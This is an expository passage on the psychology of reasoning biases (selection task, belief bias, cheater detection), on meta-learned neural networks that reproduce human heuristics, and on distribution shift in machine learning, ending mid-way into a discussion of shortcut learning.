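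Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that the dispute is mostly about rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky mainly claim that people's judgments depart from accepted standards on many problems. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists mainly claim that people reason well on many other problems, especially when the information comes in a suitable form. Both claims can be true, and the two sides contradict each other only in their slogans, such as the claims that the mind is hopelessly irrational or that cognitive illusions disappear.

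Much in the exchange supports this. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the disagreement had less psychological substance than it seemed to, and Gigerenzer acknowledged that they had been first to show that using counts affects whether people follow the conjunction rule. He also denied having claimed that all judgments of frequency are sound. But they still disagree about whether to score a degree of belief in a single event at all. People can't avoid such beliefs. For example, a patient has to decide about one operation, and she may find several groups of past patients who resemble her, each with a different success rate.

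### Genes' interests and the person's

Keith Stanovich and Richard West reply to evolutionary defences of human judgment that a bias may be bad for the people who have it, even if it raised their ancestors' fitness. A person's own goals can conflict with spreading her genes, as when she uses contraception. Similarly, a man's tendency to overestimate women's interest in him may once have led to more children, but it can still embarrass him and lead him to bother women.

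Stanovich and West also used individual differences to investigate which standard is right. If people choose the feminist bank teller because they interpret the question's wording intelligently, the most able students should choose her most often. But students with higher scores on American college admission tests were more likely to obey the conjunction rule. This is evidence that the rule is an appropriate standard for the problem, but it isn't decisive, because admission tests also reward people for treating a question as an abstract exercise. On some base-rate problems, the more able students were no more Bayesian than the rest.

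Distinguishing between genes and persons does not refute the evolutionary explanations. Haselton and colleagues call the mind "adaptively rational" because it is well designed for problems that recurred in our ancestors' lives. For example, they suggest that a false belief that one's partner is the most amazing person in the world might encourage people to invest in a relationship and raise children. They accept that people today may want to maximize money, happiness and logic, and that comparing judgments with those standards is useful. But they argue that falling short of those standards does not show bad design. Someone can agree with that and still want to correct the judgment, just as the user of an AI model can want an answer that its training score did not reward.

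## How subject matter affects human logical reasoning

In formal logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This depends only on the argument's form, so its subject makes no difference. But people's answers to logic problems also depend on the subject. Psychologists use the term "content effect" for a change in logical performance caused by changing an argument's subject but not its form.

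Someone who couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones would do equally badly with arguments about cigarettes and arguments about A, B and C, so ignorance of logic alone wouldn't produce a content effect. To find one, a researcher has to compare two problems with the same form and show that people solve one more often than the other.

### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test, the selection task, in 1966. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The person has to decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

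Let P stand for having a D and Q for having a 3. The rule is then "if P, then Q", and only a card with a D and no 3 (P and not-Q) breaks it.

| Card | Turn it over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| D (P) | Yes | Any number but 3 on the back would break the rule |
| F (not-P) | No | The rule does not apply to cards without a D |
| 3 (Q) | No | Any letter on the back fits the rule, since cards without a D may also have a 3 |
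| 7 (not-Q) | Yes | A D on the back would break the rule |

The correct choice is D and 7 (P and not-Q), but few people make it. In results Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, 46 percent chose P and Q, 33 percent chose P alone, and only 4 percent chose P and not-Q. Mathematical training helps, but Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which academic mathematicians were right less than half the time.

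In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. If the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, the officer should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. According to Nautilus, 75 percent of participants got this right.

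Familiar content alone doesn't reliably improve reasoning. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that Griggs and Cox failed to repeat two earlier successes, with rules about travel and postage, when they tested American participants. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, counted 19 experiments with realistic rules on topics such as transport, food and school. Three found a substantial improvement, two found a weak one and 14 found none. By contrast, all 16 experiments with rules like the drinking law found a substantial improvement.

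### Belief bias

People also tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Here are two of them, slightly reworded:

1. No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
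2. No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

The arguments have the same form, with "cigarettes" and "addictive things" swapped, and both are invalid. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the first argument's premises could be true, but its conclusion would be false. But most people believe the first conclusion and disbelieve the second.

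Evans and colleagues also used valid arguments with both kinds of conclusion. The premises of the first argument, for example, do prove that some cigarettes are not addictive. Students read the premises, usually in a short prose passage, and judged whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
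|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

The students had some grasp of logic, since they accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid. When the conclusions were believable, validity made no difference in the first experiment but a difference of 20 to 24 percentage points in the others, so the 92 percent acceptance rate for invalid arguments in the first experiment was probably unusually high. Even when the instructions in the third experiment stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, they accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

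*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares two explanations for why belief matters more when an argument is invalid. In "selective scrutiny", people examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. In "misinterpreted necessity", they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and feel free to go by what they believe when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out.

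Evans and colleagues had some evidence on this from students who thought aloud. If selective scrutiny were the cause, students should have gone on from the conclusion to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so on 31 percent of those problems and 27 percent of the others, a difference too small to explain the results. Even when students worked forward from the premises, they accepted 54 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which fits misinterpreted necessity better. But the materials may also have contributed, because other students had rated the believable conclusions very believable and the unbelievable ones only mildly unbelievable.

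### Looking for cheaters

One explanation of the drinking problem is that people can easily think of examples, such as a teenager with a beer. Cosmides proposed instead that natural selection gave humans a specialized ability to reason about social exchange. In a social contract, as she defines it, a person has to give something up or meet some other requirement to be entitled to a benefit. Such cooperation can't evolve unless individuals can detect cheaters, who take the benefit without meeting the requirement. If she is right, people will check anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not met the requirement.

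To rule out memory as the explanation, she made up rules about fictitious cultures. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man had to earn with a tattoo. In another, the rule merely described who ate what, perhaps because men with tattoos lived where cassava grew. Of 24 Harvard students, 75 percent chose P and not-Q when the rule was a social contract, compared with 21 percent when it was a description. In a second experiment, which used a private exchange instead of a law, the figures were 71 and 25 percent. The students did worse on a familiar rule about transport (46 percent in the first experiment and 38 percent in the second) than on the unfamiliar contracts, so memory of particular cases can't be the whole explanation.

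These results might only mean that social contracts help people reason logically. Cosmides therefore switched the two halves of the rule. This changes which cards are logically correct to choose, but not which cards represent potential cheaters.

| | If he eats cassava, he has a tattoo | If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Cards that could reveal a cheater | Eats cassava (P), no tattoo (not-Q) | Eats cassava (Q), no tattoo (not-P) |
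| Chose those cards | 75% | 67% |
| Cards that could break "if P, then Q" | Eats cassava (P), no tattoo (not-Q) | Has a tattoo (P), eats no cassava (not-Q) |
| Chose those cards | 75% | 4% |

In the switched version of the private exchange, 75 percent of participants chose not-P and Q, the cards that could reveal a cheater, and nobody chose P and not-Q. People rarely choose not-P and Q on other selection tasks, and neither memory nor a general improvement in logic would lead them to do so.

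There is good evidence that people looked for cheaters, but it doesn't show that the ability evolved. Cosmides acknowledges that her experiments did not test its origin. Her subjects, Harvard students, had spent some twenty years paying for things, queuing and noticing people who didn't, so they could have learned to look for cheaters and then applied that habit to the experimental rule about cassava.

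In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn "permission schemas", general patterns for rules of the form "to do A, you must first satisfy P". On their theory, people should do well with any rule they recognize as a permission, even if nobody gains a benefit or gives anything up. In one of their experiments, 61 percent of participants solved a problem that stated only this general form, compared with 19 percent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission problem stated its rule twice and mentioned an authority checking regulations, while the letters-and-numbers problem did neither. She suggested a fairer comparison problem, in which a scientist checks whether "if one takes action A, then situation B will occur".

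Cosmides also reports that permission rules without a benefit and a cost did not produce the same choices. If so, people's schemas are narrower than Cheng and Holyoak supposed. But a narrow schema can still be learned, because exchanges with a cost and a benefit are among the most common and consequential permissions in a person's life.

### Whether the social versions pose the same problem

A content effect requires two problems with the same form, and it isn't clear that the drinking problem and the card problem have the same form. In the card problem, a person has to find out whether a rule is true. In the drinking problem, she assumes that the law is in force and looks for people breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but doesn't make it false. *A cheater-detection module?* contrasts problems of the form "if P, then Q", which people usually fail, with those of the form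 "if P, then must Q", which they usually solve, and doubts that an evolved ability to detect cheaters is needed to explain the difference.

Cosmides partly avoids the problem by asking for violations in every version and often using the same sentence for the contract and the description. Including the word "must" in a rule is also not enough for people to succeed. Another of her tasks used an office rule about which code a clerk must mark on student documents, and only 12 to 33 percent of students solved it.

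However, people can understand the same sentence differently in different stories. Cosmides herself argues that they supply a missing "must" or "may" to suit the exchange. They take "if he has a tattoo, he eats cassava" to mean that he *may* eat it. A tattooed man who eats something else then breaks no rule, so there is no point in checking him. The students who chose not-P and Q therefore gave a sensible answer to the problem as they understood it, much as some people do with Linda the bank teller.

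This makes understanding the rule a large part of the task. In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue that how people understand the rule determines which cards they choose. On their account, people work out testable consequences of the rule, starting with those that come to mind most easily. They stop once the rule seems relevant enough, and choose the cards that test the consequences they have thought of. Information is more relevant the more it tells a person and the less effort it takes to process.

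With the letters and numbers, the rule most easily brings to mind cards with both a D and a 3, so people choose D and 3. Now suppose that a printing machine has been putting the wrong numbers behind its Ds, and an engineer says she has fixed it. The rule now means that no more cards have a D without a 3, and the obvious cards to check are D and 7. Nobody in this story receives a benefit or gives anything up in return. If Cosmides's account were the only explanation, the story should not help people choose correctly, but Sperber and colleagues did improve performance with similar changes of context, using rules that were not social contracts. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) later tested the predictions of Sperber and colleagues' account on rules that the same participants checked both as descriptions and as requirements.

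Sperber and Girotto conclude in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that comprehension tends to determine people's choices in the selection task. If they are right, even a large difference in choices between two versions of the task is weak evidence about how people reason once they have understood a rule. People might still have an evolved ability to detect cheaters, but researchers would need other tests to find it.

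### When choosing P and Q makes sense

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, question the standard used to judge people's answers. They treat the cards as possible evidence about a general rule and ask which card should be most informative. Suppose somebody suspects that a stall's oysters make people ill. She would ask people who ate the oysters (P) how they feel, and people who are ill (Q) what they ate. She would be unlikely to ask everyone in town who feels fine (not-Q), since few of them ate the oysters.

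A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Of 1,000 cards, 100 have P and 200 have Q. Either every P card has Q, or P and Q are unrelated, in which case 20 of the 100 P cards have Q. A person who thinks these equally likely turns over one card. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of a particular result under the two hypotheses. The information she can expect is

*I* = *H*((*a* + *b*)/2) − ½[*H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*)]

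where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures uncertainty in bits. One bit would settle the question.

| Card | Result | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q on the back | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Q | P on the back | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| not-Q | P on the back | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| not-P | Q on the back | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

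Someone testing the rule "if P, then Q" who can turn over two kinds of card should choose P and Q, as 46 percent of people did in the 1970 results. A not-Q card could refute the rule by having P on the back, but it probably won't, even if the rule is false. Choosing P and Q is best here because both are assumed to be rare. If 500 cards have P and 600 have Q, the not-Q card is worth 0.31 bits and the Q card only 0.09, so the person should choose P and not-Q.

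This account predicts that people will choose Q less often when they think the properties are common, whereas Cosmides's theory makes no such prediction for rules outside social exchange. Critics disputed both the account's standard for correct reasoning and its fit to the data. In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater modified the model to fit more of the data but defended the standard, which Evans and Over had called incorrect. They also rejected Laming's claim that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic.

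If the rule covers only the four cards on the table, nothing on the back of the 3 can break it, so there is no point in turning it over, however rare Ds are elsewhere. Choosing P and Q is then a mistake, but an understandable one, because people seldom meet general claims that apply to only four things.

### Using knowledge and setting it aside

Belief bias can't be explained away by a similar dispute about interpretation, because the instructions told students to assume the premises were true and judge only what followed. Yet the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is useful. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false. A person who hears a neat proof that some cigarettes are not addictive is therefore usually right to doubt it, even if she can't find the flaw. If she already has good reason to believe a conclusion, accepting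 a bad argument for it does little harm.

People can set their knowledge aside when the logic is easy. Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models the same reasoning tasks. In one, they had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Most people answered such questions correctly, and the researchers detected no effect of content on their accuracy. But on the harder syllogisms, people again tended to accept conclusions they believed.

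The habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true does most harm when a person's job is to judge the argument itself. Evidence that the judge has told a juror to disregard may still convince her that the defendant is guilty. She has to decide whether the remaining evidence proves guilt, and her belief makes a gap in that evidence harder to notice.

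## Trained networks that arrive at known heuristics

The experiments on cheating, foraging and winning streaks did not establish whether participants had inherited their rules or learned them. Researchers can't rerun human history in a different environment to see which rules people would develop, but they can run a comparable test on a neural network because they choose its training data.

The usual method is meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. Like the toy network that misjudged distances in fog, a meta-learned network has fixed weights once training ends, but it also keeps a memory of the current task. In a recurrent network, this memory is a list of numbers that changes after every example, so earlier examples affect later answers.

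The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe an environment as a distribution of tasks, and draw a task from it.
2. Let the network work through the task, with feedback after each answer, and add up its loss.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with new tasks.
4. Fix the weights, present fresh tasks and measure the network's strategy.

If nothing limits the network, its answers come close to those of Bayesian inference with the environment as the prior. Its strategy then shows what an unrestricted network learns from the environment.

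The measurement in the last step is needed because a network's strategy can differ from the training procedure that produced it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review of the method, describes networks from 2016 that were trained with a "model-free" procedure, which only made rewarded actions more likely. The trained networks still showed signs of "model-based" learning, which uses knowledge of what each action leads to.

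### Putting a price on complexity

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, used meta-learning to ask where heuristics come from and why people use one rather than another. Each of their tasks consisted of ten pairs of options. An option had four cues, which were numbers instead of the yes-or-no cues in the example of the American cities. Four hidden weights, drawn at random for each task, set how much each cue counted and in which direction. The probability that option A was better than option B was

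P(A is better) = Φ[(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄) / (√2 σ)]

where *x*₁ is the difference between A and B on the first cue, and so on. Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and σ is the amount of noise. Binz and colleagues set the noise so that an ideal observer, a model that estimates the weights by Bayesian inference, would be right 85 percent of the time by the tenth pair. The network had to estimate the weights too, from the feedback after each pair.

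This environment had three versions. In the first, the cues always appeared in order of importance, from largest weight to smallest, but a cue could count for or against an option. In the second, a higher number on any cue always favoured an option, but the order of importance was unknown. The third had neither regularity. The networks had to learn these facts from training, which ran for a million rounds of 32 tasks each.

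Training minimized the sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + β × description length

The prediction loss is the sum of −log *p* over the ten pairs, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if *p* is 0.9, and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5.

Description length is the amount of information needed to store the network's weights. A weight that must have an exact value takes more storage than one that can vary without doing harm, and a weight of zero can be dropped. Formally, description length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[*q*(Θ)‖*p*(Θ)], which measures how far *q*, the distribution of weights that training produces, departs from *p*, a prior chosen beforehand. Here the prior favoured weights of zero.

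The number β sets how heavily training penalises description length. Suppose that using a second cue would reduce the prediction loss by 0.3 per task but add 50 units to the description length. At β = 0.01 the added penalty is 0.5, which is more than the reduction in loss, so training favours the simpler network. If β is 0.003, the penalty falls to 0.15 and training favours using the second cue. Binz and colleagues call a network trained in this way bounded meta-learned inference.

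To identify the strategies, they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For *d* cues with estimated weights *w*, ignoring plus and minus signs, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*| / (2*d* Σᵢ *wᵢ*)

Equal weights give zero. If one cue has all the weight, the result is 1 − 1/*d*, or 0.75 with four cues. The two sets of weights used earlier to compare take-the-best with equal weighting fall in between.

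| Weights | Gini coefficient | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Equal weighting |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.18 | Weighted combination |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 | Weighted combination that leans on the first cue |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | Single cue |

### The networks with and without the price

With β at 0.01, the network in the first environment had coefficients close to the maximum. It decided using the top cue alone, which is equivalent to take-the-best when the cues are finely graded numbers and the first one nearly always distinguishes the options. In the second environment, the coefficients stayed near zero, so the network weighted the cues equally. In the third, they covered the whole range, and the network weighted the cues differently from one task to the next.

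These results make sense given what a network can leave out in each case. If the top cue is always the most important, a network can drop its connections to the other three and still have the most useful one. If every cue points the same way, adding them up works reasonably well without learning anything about the specific task. When neither holds, no shortcut suits all tasks, and the network has to learn from feedback which cues matter.

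As a control, Binz and colleagues trained another network on the same tasks with β set to zero, which removed the penalty on complexity. In the first environment, this network leaned towards a single cue at the start of a task, but many of its later decisions combined several. In the second, it weighted the cues roughly equally at first and moved away from this as it received feedback. The environment alone therefore produced only an early tendency towards each heuristic, and networks used the heuristics consistently only when training also penalized complexity.

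In these environments, training produced a more complex strategy when complexity was not penalized, which counts against the strong claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no extra effort. The control also fits the account of heuristics as extremely strong priors, since a few pieces of feedback changed the initial assumptions of the unrestricted network but not those of the restricted one.

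The ideal observer is a less useful comparison because Binz and colleagues gave it the same prior in all three environments. That prior did not include the ranking or the directions, so it is unsurprising that the observer did not use a heuristic.

### Three experiments with people

The simulations predict, before anyone sees the choices, which strategy people should use. That answers, at least for this task, the complaint that a theorist can always find some heuristic to fit a judgment. Binz and colleagues tested the predictions on students at the University of Marburg. The students used numbers describing each of two aliens to judge which would win a sports contest, and learned the answer after every choice. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten choices.

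| Information given | Cues | Participants | Correct choices | Model that best described each participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | Single cue 23, others 5 |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting 24 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | Bounded network 9, equal weighting 6, others 8 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | Bounded network 22, ideal observer 3, equal weighting 2 |

For the first two rows, the researchers left the bounded network out of the comparison for individual participants because it made nearly the same predictions as the heuristic.

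The first two experiments are striking because the students could see all the numbers without paying or searching for them. Earlier evidence for one-reason decisions came mostly from studies in which people had to pay for cues, uncover them one by one or recall them from memory. When people could see all the information from the start, most studies found that they combined it. Binz and colleagues suggest that people in those studies did so because they did not know the ranking or the directions of the cues.

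The third prediction has weaker support. The researchers first ran the experiment with four cues, as in the simulations, but only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, and no model clearly described the group. They then made the task easier by using two cues. The result in the last row is clear, but two cues leave much less room for strategies to differ and give the students less reason to simplify.

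The bounded network also described the combined choices in the first two experiments better than the heuristics did. In the first, this was partly because it could represent different degrees of simplicity. It fitted twelve students better than the single-cue rule did, and their choices implied a lower penalty on storage than the other students' choices did. Binz and colleagues report that in all three experiments, students whose choices implied a higher penalty also decided faster. Nobody fitted the penalty to response times, so this link is some evidence that the penalty reflects a real difference between people.

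In the second experiment, the network's advantage came almost entirely from the first choice in each task. The students already knew that higher numbers were better, so they did well before receiving any feedback. The equal-weighting model was not given this information and had to learn whether its one shared weight was positive or negative. But psychologists usually define equal weighting with the directions already known, and a version of the model that was given them might have matched the students on the first choice too.

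A simpler explanation of the main results is that the students followed the instructions. Someone told that the top number is the best predictor may take this as advice to use that number, and someone told that higher numbers always help may just add them up. Neither strategy requires long experience of similar tasks. The students improved within each task but not from one task to the next, which Binz and colleagues take as a sign that the students had acquired their strategies before the experiment. We should expect the same pattern if the students worked out a strategy from the instructions and kept to it.

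### Learning to infer

A limited network can also acquire biases that do not look like sensible shortcuts. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman trained networks to approximate Bayes' rule from a prior and evidence. According to Binz and colleagues, restricting the size of these networks reproduced many human biases, including base-rate neglect and conservatism (giving new evidence too little weight).

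These are opposite errors, so a general shortage of capacity cannot explain when each occurs. In the theory of learning to infer, the errors also depend on which questions the network was trained on. A network too small to answer every question well learns to answer the common ones accurately, and neglects information that made little difference to those answers.

Bayes' rule has a convenient form for showing this:

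log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds contain the base rate, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a network can represent only one of these two terms. In its training questions, both terms average zero and vary independently, but the prior term has a variance of 0.25 and the evidence term has a variance of 4. The base rates are therefore mostly near 50:50, while the evidence ranges from very weak to very strong. The network's average squared error is 0.25 if it uses only the evidence and 4 if it uses only the base rate, so training will make it ignore the base rate.

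The correct answer to the breast-screening problem is about 8 percent. A positive test is 8.3 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without, so this network, which gives no weight to the prior odds of 1:99, would output 89 percent, even further from the correct answer than the physicians' estimates. If the variances in training had been reversed, the network would have given no weight to the test and output 1 percent.

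Both networks did as well as their size allowed on the questions they trained on. The example is simpler than anything in the research, but it shows how one method can produce opposite biases. It also suggests that people who have mostly answered questions with similar base rates should neglect base rates more than people who have seen them vary widely, which could be tested.

### Tasks written by a language model

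In all this work, researchers invented the tasks. Binz and colleagues drew their weights from a bell curve, but it isn't clear that the cues in people's lives follow one. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make the tasks more realistic by having a language model write them. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference.

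They asked Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, to name related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to supply plausible numbers for them. This gave about 10,000 tasks for learning how one quantity depends on another, about 10,000 for sorting things into categories, and about 7,000 for each of three kinds of decision between two options. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, and compared it with people across 15 experiments. The transformer started from scratch and received only numbers, so it could draw on the statistics of the tasks but not on anything else Claude had learned.

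The results are most convincing for relations between two quantities. About 75 percent of the generated relations were straight lines, mostly rising and passing near zero. People have matching biases. They learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and when they have seen only the middle part of a line that starts well above zero, they guess too low outside that part, especially at the lower end. The network made the same errors. It also matched the curves that 177 people drew through scatter plots more closely than a network trained on a hand-written mixture of functions did. Within the range of the data, its average squared error was 0.017, compared with 0.026 for the other network. Beyond that range, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042, respectively.

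The main test for categories was a classic set of six problems about objects that vary in three features, such as size, shape and colour. In the easiest problem, one feature determines the category, and in the hardest, people have to memorize every object. Jagadish and colleagues write that the problems were difficult for their network in the same order as for people, but their averages show this only for the easiest and hardest problems. People made errors on 5.7 percent of trials in the second problem and 12.1 percent in the fifth, while the network's error rates on the four middle problems were all between 8.3 and 8.9 percent, and slightly higher on the second than on the others. The network was still much closer to people than one trained on artificial categories, which made errors on 41 percent of trials in the second problem.

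Jagadish and colleagues also estimated how often each of several models would best explain a person's choices. In a repetition of four of the six problems, the figure was 43 percent for their network and 41 percent for an older Bayesian model. They think the comparison favors the older model because it did not count the settings that model had taken from an earlier study.

### Whether the environment was enough

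The decision tasks are relevant to the earlier control because Jagadish and colleagues did not penalize complexity. They conclude that adaptation to realistic tasks is enough to explain much of human cognition, and that their networks use the same heuristics as people. If so, the storage penalty would be unnecessary.

Their measurements do not support this for one-reason decisions. When Claude had listed the cues in order of importance, the network's average Gini coefficient on the tenth choice was 0.34, below the 0.38 for weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and less than half of the 0.75 for a single cue. The network gave the first cue the most weight but also used others. The coefficient was 0.07, close to equal weighting, when higher values were meant to predict better outcomes, and 0.18 with neither instruction. The three coefficients rank in the order predicted earlier, but 0.34 looks more like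 the result for the network without a storage cost than for the one with it.

The tasks may be partly responsible. When asked to put the most predictive cue first, Claude did so in only 52 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent when not asked. Another cue was therefore better in about half the tasks, which would make it hard for a network to learn to rely on the first one. Claude did better with the cues' directions, as 92 percent pointed the right way, up from 79 percent.

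Jagadish and colleagues also compared their networks only with the choices of Binz's students who knew neither the ranking nor the directions. Their network beat the single-cue rule, equal weighting and two other networks there, but people are not expected to use a simple heuristic in those conditions. They did not include the bounded network in the comparison, so these data do not yet show whether a storage penalty is needed. They say that their models largely ignore cognitive limits, and in 2025 some of them published a bounded version for category learning.

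### The modeller's choices

Researchers still influence the environment when they use a language model to generate it. Jagadish and colleagues also tried GPT-4, but rejected its tasks because they were too uniform and resembled artificial ones. That decision was reasonable, but it shows that the environment depends on which model generates it.

A more serious worry is that Claude learned from text that people wrote. If people expect two quantities to rise together, they will write about such cases more often, and a language model will generate more tasks like them. A network trained on those tasks would then resemble people because it had absorbed their expectations, whether or not these were true. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that the generated data may already reflect human cognitive limits.

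The researchers compared the tasks with real data from 60 regression problems and 28 classification problems and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the rising lines are only a habit of human writing. But people also choose what to measure and how to name it, and a rising line can become a falling one if a scale of health is renamed a scale of illness. The researchers did not compare the decision tasks with real data. They only compared Claude's ranked and directed tasks with tasks it had written without instructions about ranking or direction.

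The modeller also chooses what to penalize. Binz and colleagues penalized storing the procedure that works out how to decide. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths had earlier penalized computing time, and their method arrived at take-the-best, guessing, and a new mixture of take-the-best with settling for a good enough option. According to Binz and colleagues, methods of that kind have trouble producing equal weighting. This is understandable, since adding up every cue takes time even though the rule is short. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses the task with the known ranking again, but penalizes departing from a default way of acting. Which heuristics appear can therefore depend on what the modeller penalizes, and nobody has measured the corresponding penalties in the brain.

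Binz and colleagues propose that researchers could also work backwards, assuming that people use their resources well and asking which environment would explain their behaviour. This could suggest new hypotheses, but it risks the problem that critics find in evolutionary stories, because a modeller who can adjust both the environment and the assumed resource limits can probably make almost any bias look like the best available strategy. The prediction from known rankings was a stronger test because the researchers fixed the environment before they ran the experiment.

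A network can predict people's choices very well without sharing their history. Binz and colleagues say their theory does not settle whether evolution, individual experience or both play the role in people that training plays in the network. The network learned equal weighting from millions of tasks, whereas a student may have picked it up from one sentence of instructions. Better evidence would come from groups whose surroundings differ in a known way, as the two groups of Hadza differed in their exposure to markets. If networks trained on each group's surroundings predicted how the groups' judgments differ, inheritance alone would be a poor explanation, and the modeller would have had less freedom to choose an environment that fits.

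## How learned rules fail when the distribution changes

Binz and colleagues tested their networks on new tasks from the same environment as the training tasks. Once people use a system, developers can rarely count on its tasks coming from the training environment. The toy network that estimated distances, for example, made large errors in fog. Machine-learning researchers classify such changes between training and use by what stays the same.

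### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph, and *y* the correct answer for it, which researchers call its label. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label splits in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* ∣ *y*)

Here *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) is the probability of a label given the input, and *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) is the probability of an input given the label. If *p* describes training and *q* describes use, a distribution shift is any difference between *p*(*x*, *y*) and *q*(*x*, *y*). The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives examples of the three main kinds.

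| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | A system learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, then has to do it in cartoons |
| Label shift | How often each answer is right, *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change |
| Concept shift | The relation between them, *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | Often *p*(*x*) | A translation system moves to a part of the United States with a different name for soft drinks |

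Label shift can also change the right answer for a given input. In the breast-screening problem, 1 percent of the women had cancer, and a positive test meant an 8 percent chance of it. In a clinic where 10 percent of the women have cancer, a positive test means a 48 percent chance, even though the test works as before. A network that had learned to answer "8 percent" would greatly underestimate the risk there.

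A cue fails when it no longer predicts what it used to. If the cue is the system's only input, this is a concept shift. For example, the toy network's only input is blur, and in fog a blur of 2 corresponds to a distance of 100 metres instead of 200. The jewel beetles' cue failed in the same way when bottles lowered the share of females among shiny brown objects.

If the network instead receives the whole photograph, including the pale haze, this is a covariate shift, because the correct distance for any given photograph doesn't change and the training data are only missing foggy photographs. This network could learn to allow for the haze from some foggy examples. But a network that receives only the blur cannot tell fog from distance, so foggy examples would teach it a compromise that is wrong in both foggy and clear weather.

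Developers can correct for some covariate shifts by giving each training example a weight of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). If 5 percent of the training photographs show fog but 50 percent of those in use do, each foggy training photograph gets a weight of 10 and each clear one a weight of about 0.53. If no training photograph shows fog, the formula divides by zero, and weighting can't replace the missing examples.

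*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog", pictures of the animals would look the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

### How a network learns a shortcut

Often a network relies on a cue that its developers never meant it to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons:

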